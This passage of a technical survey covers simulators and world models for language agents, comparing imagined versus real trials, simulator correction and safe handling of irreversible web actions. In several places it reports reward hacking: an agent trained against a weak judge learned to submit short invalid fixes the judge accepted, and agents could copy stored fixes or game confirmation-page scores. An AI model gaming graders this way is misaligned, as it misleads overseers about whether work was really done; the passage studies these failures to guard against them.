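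which is zero when the two states make the action equally likely. For training, Huang and colleagues convert this to exp(BehR), which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent clicked on the blue kettle in a real list of search results. Given the real page, the reference agent assigns each token of that click a typical probability of 0.9. Given a predicted page without the kettle, the probability drops to 0.09, so the converted score is 0.09/0.9, or 0.1. If the predicted page includes the kettle but omits three toasters, the probability stays near 0.9 and the score near 1. The measure also penalises a prediction that makes the right action more obvious than it was on the real page, because a simulator that leaves out obstacles makes tasks look too easy.

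BehR needs a record of the real next action, so it suits training and offline testing. A running agent could use a simpler version that compares what it would do next on the predicted page and on the real one. For "Today's offers", it would choose "Buy now" on the predicted page and "go back" on the real one, while slightly wrong delivery prices would not change its choice. Neither version detects errors in details that matter only later in the task. The simpler version would also show perfect agreement if the agent made the same mistake on both pages.

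Huang and colleagues used BehR to retrain a simulator of WebShop, a test environment in which agents search an online shop for a described product. The simulator's exact-match score rose only from 79.1 to 79.2 per cent, but actions chosen in it succeeded more often in the real environment. They tested this with the small model Qwen3-8B, which could complete 29 of 200 tasks in the real environment. The model attempted the tasks inside the simulator, and they replayed its actions in the real environment. The replay succeeded on 10 of those 29 tasks with the original simulator and on 14 with the retrained one. For GPT-5, the corresponding share rose only from 73 to 74 per cent.

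The original simulator of TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was far too easy. A very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, completed none of the 200 real games, but the simulator counted 85 of its attempts as successes. Retraining with BehR cut these false successes to 19.

The gain for planning was much smaller. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 14.5 per cent of WebShop tasks without a simulator, 24.0 per cent when it used the original simulator to simulate one step for each of several candidate actions, and 25.5 per cent when it used the retrained simulator. The difference between the two simulators was three tasks in 200.

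### Turning mismatches into notes

A language agent can correct its simulator without retraining it, by adding notes to the prompt. But the model that writes the notes may invent some of them, so the agent needs a way to decide which to keep.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2025) describe LWM-Planner, an agent that simulates up to three steps ahead. After each attempt at a task, a language model uses that experience to propose short facts, such as "(2,1) is a hole". The system replays the attempt in the simulator with the proposed fact in the prompt, and keeps the fact only if the simulator's next-step predictions come closer to what really happened. The system also drops any fact that observations in the next attempt contradict.

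One test was a text version of FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. On a four-by-four board, LWM-Planner fell into a different hole in each of its first four attempts and reached the goal on the fifth. A ReAct agent, which kept no memory between attempts, repeatedly fell into the same few holes and never reached the goal in 83 attempts.

Most of the benefit came from the facts rather than the simulation. On 134 household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, the average return was 10.4 for LWM-Planner, 8.5 for an agent that had the facts but did not simulate, and 5.0 for plain ReAct. In a small crafting game, adding simulation to the facts made almost no difference (150.3 with simulation, 149.7 without).

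Holt and colleagues call their filter a hindsight check. It tests a fact on the same attempt that suggested it, so a coincidence can pass. After one successful crossing of the FrozenLake board, the agent also recorded holes on three squares off its route. These were sensible guesses, since most squares off the safe path were holes, but replaying the route could not test them.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, a system that checks predictions at every step instead of over whole attempts. The agent writes a prediction with each action, unless neither its current view nor its notes mention the object it needs. After the action, a language model summarizes the real state, and a second prompt has a model compare the summary with the prediction. If they contradict each other, a third prompt has a model look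 for the cause and write a rule. For example, if the agent expected to put an object on a table from across the room and the environment rejected the action, the rule would be to walk to the table first. WorldMind also saves summaries of successful attempts.

WorldMind raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 41.2 to 49.2 per cent on EB-ALFRED and from 41.6 to 50.8 per cent on EB-Habitat, two simulated household benchmarks. The best competing method reached 45.6 and 48.4 per cent, respectively. The rules and the success summaries were both active in these runs, so the gains can't be credited to the checks alone.

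WorldMind's judge flags only direct contradictions and ignores irrelevant details, which keeps trivial differences out of the notes but also lets vague predictions pass. If the agent predicted "a page of products" and the click opened a page of garden furniture, the judge would find no contradiction, and the agent would learn nothing from the wasted click.

WorldEvolver compares predictions with observations more systematically. It breaks both texts into simple statements, such as "fridge 1 is open" and "apple 1 is in fridge 1", so differences in wording do not count as mismatches. When the statements differ, a language model writes a rule, which starts with an evidence score of 1. Later observations raise or lower the score, and a rule drops out of the prompt if its score falls to zero.

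The score matters because a single mismatch may be due to chance. If another customer buys the last blue kettle, a rule that the shop has no blue kettles would be wrong as soon as new stock arrives. But WorldEvolver changes a rule's score by only one divided by the number of stored rules, so with 20 rules in memory, it would take 20 more contradictions than confirmations to remove a bad one.

### When better predictions barely change decisions

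WorldEvolver also stores every real action with the states before and after it. To predict the result of a new action, the simulator receives the five stored cases whose actions share the most words with the new one. The stored cases improved accuracy far more than the rules did. With Google's Gemma-4-26B as the simulator, exact matches in ALFWorld rose from 3.6 per cent to 7.5 per cent with the rules alone, 47.2 per cent with the stored cases alone, and 52.9 per cent with both. In ScienceWorld, a text environment for simple experiments, the figures were 0.4, 2.7, 34.7 and 51.6 per cent, in the same order.

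A third component averages the probabilities that the simulator assigned to the words in its prediction and hides the prediction from the agent if the average falls below a threshold. The table shows how often ReAct agents completed a task in at least one of five attempts.

| | No simulator | WorldEvolver without the filter | WorldEvolver with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
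| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

The filter helped in every row, but WorldEvolver did not reliably outperform the stronger model working without a simulator. With a second style of agent, GPT-5.4-mini lost three points in ALFWorld and gained three in ScienceWorld, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can infer the effects of many actions by itself.

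They also tested how much prediction accuracy matters by erasing the agents' memory from earlier tasks. Exact matches fell from 52.9 to 43.9 per cent in ALFWorld and from 51.6 to 20.7 per cent in ScienceWorld, but task success fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. A wrong prediction makes the agent fail a task only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. The agents in the success test also kept their memory through all five attempts at a task, so they could still learn from the first few.

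The filter assumes that confident predictions tend to be right, so a bias that the simulator repeats with high probability would pass through it. The filter also needs word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Keeping predictions out of the record

A check works only if the agent can tell what it observed from what it imagined. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe an agent that tries to open a door and predicts that the door is now open, although it is still closed. If the agent does not verify this, it plans its route through the door. When it fails to enter the next room, it may still believe the door is open and look for another explanation.

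Writing the prediction into the agent's history as a fact makes this worse. Later prompts contain "the door is open" in the same form as real observations, and every new prediction builds on it. The agent also judges later predictions against its history, so a false entry can make a correct prediction look like a mismatch. A safer log keeps separate entries for the action, the prediction and the observation, and marks anything the agent has not yet observed as unverified.

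Song and Cai measure the problem with a hallucinated-state rate, the share of statuses in a plan (such as whether a subtask is complete) that the agent predicted wrongly. Their remedy, Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network trained on real transitions. Before each action, the system compares the changes the language model expects with those the network predicts. If the two sets overlap very little, the language model has to revise its prediction or its action. Like ensemble disagreement, this comparison gives a warning before the agent acts, but it can't replace a real observation, because both predictions may be wrong.

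In live tests with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of planning task, Hybrid-WM cut the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent but used about 20 per cent more tokens. The agent's beliefs were more accurate with Hybrid-WM, but it completed every task with or without it. In the paper's main comparison, Hybrid-WM succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time, against 66.8 per cent for an agent that only replans, but most of those figures come from a program calibrated to imitate GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. In a live test in which the agent had to follow links in a database of facts, success rose from 83.3 to 87.2 per cent, but about 80 per cent of the predicted statuses were still wrong.

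An agent can still use unverified predictions. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026), the planner uses predictions to discard unpromising options, but commits to a plan only after checking its conditions against real information. A wrong prediction then mostly wastes time, whereas an agent that treats predicted conditions as true can fail without noticing.

### Finding the step to repair

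In a long plan, the step where a mismatch appears may not be the step that caused it. An agent that misreads a delivery date early may notice the problem only at checkout, after it has chosen a shop, a product and a payment method based on that date. If it corrects only the checkout step, the other choices stay wrong.

Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent a plan as a network in which each step is linked to the steps that use its result. They model two kinds of error, wrong results and wrong links (such as a step that relies on an outdated search). Each kind can carry over to the next step and can also cause the other kind. If a wrong result passes on a fraction p of its error and a wrong link a fraction q, and each turns into the other at rates r and s, the total error eventually multiplies at every step by

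ρ = [p + q + √((p − q)² + 4rs)] / 2.

With p = q = 0.8, each kind of error would shrink by 20 per cent per step if it could not cause the other. With r = s = 0.3 as well, ρ = 1.1, so the error grows by 10 per cent per step. A modest error in a heavily connected part of the plan can therefore do more damage than the largest visible error.

Their method, ReCore, looks for a small group of linked steps whose correction reduces this growth the most. It starts from steps that have both a large error and strong connections, then adds neighbours one at a time as long as each addition helps. Song and Cai inserted errors into 50 artificial plans of about 26 steps each and used them to compare ReCore with simpler rules.

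| What the method repairs | Steps repaired | Error 32 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| The largest visible error | 1.0 | 185 |
| The five largest errors | 5.0 | 108 |
| Everything within two links of the largest error | 18.3 | 93 |
| The chain of errors downstream | 7.3 | 61 |
| ReCore's group of linked steps | 8.3 | 6.3 |

The simulation assumes that the system repairs each selected step correctly, but a real agent might not. Song and Cai separately tested whether GPT-4o-mini could name the step that caused the failure. It succeeded 50 per cent of the time when it saw only ReCore's selection and 24 per cent when it saw the whole plan, which took two and a half times as many tokens.

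ReCore's selection included the decisive mistake in 80 per cent of 30 recorded failures of teams of AI agents, compared with 60 per cent for the two-link rule. The recordings had no error measurements for individual steps. An agent that stores a prediction for every action would have at least a rough measurement at each step, the mismatch between its prediction and what it observed.

### Retraining on failures

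Notes can correct simulators that read text, but a latent simulator has no prompt, so its developers have to correct it through further training. Sommer and Schilling did this after studying the failures of RP1, a neural network they had trained to improve plans inside a fixed simulator, LeWorldModel. One task was to pick up and move a cube with a robot arm. When the gripper missed, LeWorldModel often predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

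Improving the search can't fix this, because in the simulator a missed grasp works as well as a successful one. Sommer and Schilling instead ran the trained planner in the real task environment, recorded its attempts, including the failures, and trained the simulator further on those recordings. They then retrained the planner in the corrected simulator.

| Success on cube goals 25 actions away | Before | After |
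|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, all attempts | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM, all attempts | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| LeWorldModel, "hard" score | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, "hard" score | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing counts as successful in 56 per cent of these attempts, so Sommer and Schilling rescale the results to run from 0 for doing nothing to 100 for perfect success. This "hard" score uses the same tasks, not harder ones. With PLDM, retraining cut the share of failed attempts from 14.7 to 6.7 per cent. Wrongly predicted grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel but did not disappear.

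Failures are valuable training data because they show where the search went wrong. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a simulator to predict the output of machine-learning programs and deliberately kept failed runs in the training data. A simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where the search needs it most. *WMLLM* (2026) makes checking predictions part of the agent's own training. The agent must predict the consequences of a proposed solution before acting, and its prediction error is part of the training signal.

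Developers can also choose which predictions to check. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model serves as the simulator, predicting how well proposed research experiments will turn out. The researchers run a few of the top-rated experiments and add the results to the examples the simulator reads. Overestimates are most likely among the top-rated proposals, so even a few real runs can expose them. The same paper describes another system that rescales predicted rewards to fit real results, using a function that always rises with the prediction. This can correct scores that are too high overall, but it can't reverse the order of two candidates, so a planner that takes the highest score would still choose the same one.

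### What a check cannot catch

As with replanning, the agent can compare its prediction with the real observation only after acting, so the check can't prevent the first bad action. If a click unexpectedly submits an order, noticing the mismatch helps only with later purchases.

Checks also cover only the actions the planner chooses. Because the planner favours overrated actions, the checks soon expose many of the simulator's overly optimistic predictions. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that "Add to basket" will show an out-of-stock message, the action gets a low score, so the agent never clicks it and never observes that the prediction was wrong. Correcting a simulator with these checks alone can therefore leave it too pessimistic about actions that would have worked.

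The same gap exists within a chosen plan. When K is smaller than H, the agent can check the later predictions only if it keeps to the same plan. If it changes the plan, those predictions describe a situation that never occurs.

Some mistakes produce no mismatch between predicted and real observations. The TwoRoom planner that stopped near the wall could have done so even with a perfect simulator, because the fault was in its score. To catch this kind of error, the agent has to compare the predicted score with its actual progress on the task, which it may not know until much later. Effects that the agent can't see, such as the contaminated chopping board described earlier, are even harder to catch.

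After retraining, the planner searches the corrected simulator for the best-looking plan and may find an error elsewhere. Sommer and Schilling report that retraining reduced exploitation but didn't end it, and that they can't yet say when it will recur. Developers therefore have to repeat the check with the newly trained planner, because recordings of the old one may not include the situations the new one steers toward.

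## Choosing between imagining an action and trying it

A prediction check only helps after the agent has chosen an action. If the agent can try several actions for real and keep the best result, it can base its choice on what happened. The simulator's error then no longer affects the score, and the only error left comes from whatever judges the result, such as a language model that rates progress from a web page. Real execution is therefore the strongest limit on model exploitation. The kettle-shopping agent would open "Today's offers" and see garden furniture, so it could not reward a button that the simulator made up.

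An agent can try actions in the live environment and go back when a path looks poor. It can also experiment in a copy that it can reset, or use the simulator to narrow down a long list of candidates and try only those that remain for real.

### Searching on the website itself

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, introduced the tree-search method that WebDreamer was later compared with. Their agent keeps a list of pages it has reached, ranked by score, and repeats four steps:

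1. Return to the highest-ranked page that it has not yet examined.
2. Have GPT-4o rate that page 20 times, on the same scale that WebDreamer uses, and average the ratings.
3. Ask GPT-4o for 20 suggested next actions and keep the five most frequent.
4. Carry out each of the five and add the resulting pages to the list. A new page has the score of the page before it until the agent examines it.

The search stops when a page scores high enough or the agent has examined 20 pages. The agent then goes to the best page it found. To return to a previous page, the system uses the reset and replay described earlier, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

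On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent. The relative gain was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7 to 22.2 per cent. But search can take up to 20 times as many model calls. WebDreamer, which only imagined the alternatives, took about a quarter as long as search.

GPT-4o still made errors when it judged real pages. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded on 24.5 per cent without search, 28.5 per cent with search when GPT-4o rated each page once, and 37.0 per cent when search used the average of 20 ratings. The success rate rose to 43.5 per cent when the benchmark's success check replaced GPT-4o as the judge, although that check gives no credit for partial progress.

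### Actions a search can't take back

When the agent explores a branch of the search on a live site, which it can't reset, it may place an order, send a message or permanently delete a file. Replaying actions can also do damage. If the agent repeats "Add to basket" on a site that it hasn't reset, it may add the same item twice.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that tries reversible actions first and puts off those that may cause lasting changes. Before acting, it treats any press of the Enter key and most button clicks as potentially destructive, except for buttons whose labels suggest something harmless, such as "search" or "back". After acting, it checks what the browser sent to the server, counting requests that only fetch data as harmless and those that submit, change or delete data as destructive. After a destructive action, the agent abandons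 all earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one.

To go back, the agent opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats only the remaining steps. At each step it compares the page with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

Researchers tested these precautions on 155 WebArena tasks. An agent that considered several actions at each step, without going back, completed 85 tasks. Adding ordinary tree search lowered this to 80. Detecting destructive actions and jumping to saved addresses left the total at 80, a better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 91, and the second tab raised it to 93. Most of the gain came from changing the order in which the agent tried actions, and the two tasks gained with the second tab could be due to chance.

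The rules for detecting destructive actions are crude. Only about 37 per cent of the actions that the agent flagged in advance turned out to be destructive, so it often delayed harmless ones. The check on server requests is more reliable, but it detects an order only after the agent has placed it. On sites whose pages change constantly, the second tab may never match the stored copy, in which case the agent can't go back.

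Other systems use fixed lists of actions they won't try to undo. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes a tool that returns to the last successful step when a test fails. If that would mean undoing a save, a submission, a sent message, a permanent deletion or a payment, it stops going back and makes a new plan. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the ability to undo past actions is the rarest of the capabilities it examined in agents with long-term memory, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

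Going back can also erase what the agent learned. If a reset removes the failed click from the agent's history, the agent can get stuck repeating it, as described earlier. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the environment and the agent's history together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

### Trying actions in a copy

Programming suits real trials better, because a developer can copy the agent's whole working environment. The copy has to include running programs as well as files. If the system restores only the files, a running program may still hold in memory contents that no longer exist on disk.

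Such copies used to be slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured existing methods on an agent that searches for fixes to software bugs. Two commercial-style sandboxes took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds to restore an earlier state, and copying the files back and repeating the agent's actions took about 14 seconds. Saving and restoring states took up 39 to 51 per cent of the search time. But each step changed only about 12 per cent of the program's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It restores a state in about 2 milliseconds and cuts saving and restoring to 1 to 2 per cent of the search time. At that speed, the time a trial takes depends mainly on the action and the model calls around it.

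The same idea works for several attempts at once. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system in which attempts run in separate branches, and the system makes one permanent and discards the rest. *TClone* (2026) extends copying to a live desktop with open applications, so that an agent can work there without risking the user's own computer. Copies of a whole desktop use a lot of memory, however. In the system described in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), each candidate action runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a judge compares the real screenshots, so every extra candidate needs memory for another machine.

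An agent can also make several complete attempts and submit the best one, as in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025). This is simpler than tree search but can't abandon a bad path early. In the tests by Koh and colleagues, the success rate for choosing among complete attempts levelled off at about 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for tree search on the same tasks.

A copied virtual machine is still connected to the outside world. If an agent in one sends an email or changes a shopping cart, the effect is real and may show up in other attempts that use the same account. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* lists email, cloud storage and shopping carts as places where supposedly separate attempts can interfere with one another.

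### Running only the finalists

Some trials take a long time even in a perfect copy. An agent that builds machine-learning programs may need up to nine hours to train and test one of them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, describe FOREAGENT, which writes ten candidate programs at a time and runs one. A language model reads the task, a report on the data, and two of the programs, and predicts which program will do better. It eliminates a program only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.7. The agent then runs the winner and uses the real score to guide the next round.

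The predictions are only moderately accurate. On 18,438 pairs of programs that had already been run, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better one 61.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8. When asked to rank five programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 put the best one first 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

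FOREAGENT still did well in the original tests on five scientific tasks. It reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time allowed to AIDE, an agent that runs every candidate. It also considered 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE and beat about 6 per cent more of the human competitors. A wrong prediction can discard a good program, but it can't give a bad one a high score, because the winning program has to be run.

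Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, question whether predicting a run helps at all. A simulator predicts from the task and the code, so its prediction can't contain evidence that they lack. They prove that no method that predicts the run first can beat the best possible method that chooses directly from the same information. The proof is about ideal methods, and a real model may still gain from reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek was right 61.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 55.9 per cent without it. New evidence, such as a short run on a small part of the data, can also raise the limit on how well any method can choose, but such a run is a real trial.

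Lee and colleagues therefore trained a model, ForeCritic, on the results of running 5,000 pairs of programs. It gives the probability that one program will beat another, without describing what either would do. It was right on 79.4 per cent of new pairs, and on 71.5 per cent of pairs in which it had seen neither program in training. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so its accuracy on a new kind of task could be lower.

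They then put it into three agents and, for comparison, tried a fast judge that was right on only 56 per cent of pairs. AIDE and ML-Master normally run every candidate, but with either judge they ran only the final program.

| Average over ten tasks | AIDE | ML-Master | FOREAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, original method | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.527 |
| Score, judge with 56% accuracy | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.472 |
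| Score, ForeCritic | 0.599 | 0.609 | 0.607 |
| Seconds per task, original method | 3,164 | 3,711 | 4,111 |
| Seconds per task, ForeCritic | 725 | 497 | 884 |

ForeCritic cut the time by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5 with little or no loss in score, while the weak judge lowered all three scores. The averages are only a rough guide, because each agent attempted each task once and a lower score is better on three of the ten tasks. The original FOREAGENT was slower than AIDE here and scored lower, so its sixfold speedup may not carry over to other tasks.

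*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted results to choose between bug fixes. Testing a fix normally requires a container, a packaged environment with everything the software depends on, which can be hard to build. SWE-World reads and edits files for real, because those operations take little compute and a language model might invent a file. One trained model predicts what programs would print. Another writes a test report for the finished fix, then predicts whether the fix passes.

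An agent trained in this way solved 55.0 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with one attempt at each. When the agent wrote eight fixes per bug and the second model judged each fix three times, choosing the fix with the best average score solved 68.2 per cent. For each bug, this method uses 24 simulated test runs and avoids seven of the eight real ones. The second model's judgements were correct about 75 per cent of the time, and about 22 per cent of the fixes it approved failed the real tests. A version more than twice the size was correct 77 per cent of the time.

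The gain is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the judge is given the tests and the correct fix, which a developer with a new bug would not have. Another agent, which received program output while it worked, solved 68.4 per cent of the bugs with real output but 60.2 per cent with the best simulated output. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against a weaker judge that gave no reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the judge accepted.

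### When an exact simulator made agents worse

These systems use a fixed procedure to decide when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At each step, the model could act or simulate an action first. The simulator was a clone of the current environment, so its predictions were exact, and simulating an action amounted to trying it in a copy that could be reset.

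The table compares success with and without the simulator for seven of the nine models, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Attempts in which it simulated | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
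| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points. Their gains were uneven across tasks. GPT-5 rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake but fell from 74 to 71 per cent in the house. Requiring every model to simulate before acting lowered average results on all four tasks.

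On a separate set of image questions, where the simulator was a video generator, most models hardly used it. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it on 0.2 per cent of questions. Across the study, agents misused about 15 per cent of the predicted rollouts. They repeated the same simulations, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread what they saw. Some tested a single guess and took a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several different guesses and comparing them, as WebDreamer's fixed procedure does.

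Part of the loss may come from the test's design, because each simulation used one of the task's limited steps and left fewer for real actions. The models are also older than today's strongest, and none had been trained to use a simulator.

The simulator made no errors on the four tasks, so simulator error can't explain any of these losses. A developer whose agent does worse with a learned simulator could spend months improving the simulator's predictions without improving the agent's performance. Even with a perfect simulator, the planner in the Meta-World tests described earlier still scored poorly, and the agent here still used the information poorly.

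### Reversibility, price and simulator quality

Whether to imagine an action or try it depends first on whether the agent can undo it. An agent can click a link to a delivery page to see what is there, but it should not place an order to find out what happens. It first has to predict the result, try the order on a copy of the site, or ask the user. Within one task, the agent can try real actions up to the checkout and then simulate pressing the final button.

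The choice also depends on how long the action takes. Opening a page takes seconds and training a model can take hours, so the same moderately accurate simulator may waste time on a website but be worth using in machine-learning research. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that simulators also predict the time and other resources an action will require, so that the agent can consider them before acting. Developers can also use failures in real trials to retrain the simulator.

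The simulator also has to be good enough for the choice at hand. The judge with 56 per cent accuracy lowered every agent's score, even though it was better than chance. Lee and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case, a judge with 61.5 per cent accuracy would have to consider 907 candidates to find one as good as a judge with 79.4 per cent accuracy would find among eight.

An agent can follow its model's predictions when the model is confident and run the programs when it is not. When ForeCritic gave one program in a pair at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, it was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and these predictions covered 38.3 per cent of the pairs. An agent that followed them and ran the programs in the remaining pairs would skip the trials for about 38 pairs in every 100 and choose wrongly in about two of those 38. This works only if the model's stated confidence is reliable.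 Before training on real results, the same model's average confidence was 89 per cent, but it was right 54.5 per cent of the time.

When an agent has no copy of the environment and trying actions in the real one is unsafe, simulation may be the only way to compare plans. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) addresses this case with a simulator that can gather more information about the environment before it predicts, which a simulator with a fixed prompt can't do.

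### Real scores that mislead

Trying an action shows what happens, but the score used to judge it may still measure the wrong thing. Machine-learning agents usually rank programs by a validation score, calculated on data held out from training, but the final result depends on different test data. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2 per cent of pairs. ForeCritic, which had learned from test results, picked the program with the better test score more often than this on an overlapping set of pairs, without running either program.

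Search makes the problem worse by exploiting errors in the validation score, just as it exploits errors in a simulator. If an agent runs a hundred programs and keeps the one with the highest validation score, it favours programs that suit the quirks of the validation data. Testing the chosen program on data the search never used gives a fairer estimate, but only if the agent doesn't then go back and choose again.

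An agent can also earn a real score without doing the work. In SWE-bench, the project's stored history can contain the correct fix, and an agent that copied it would pass every real test, so Sun and colleagues blocked the commands that display the fix. A shopping agent whose score depends only on reaching an order confirmation page could buy any kettle and get full marks.
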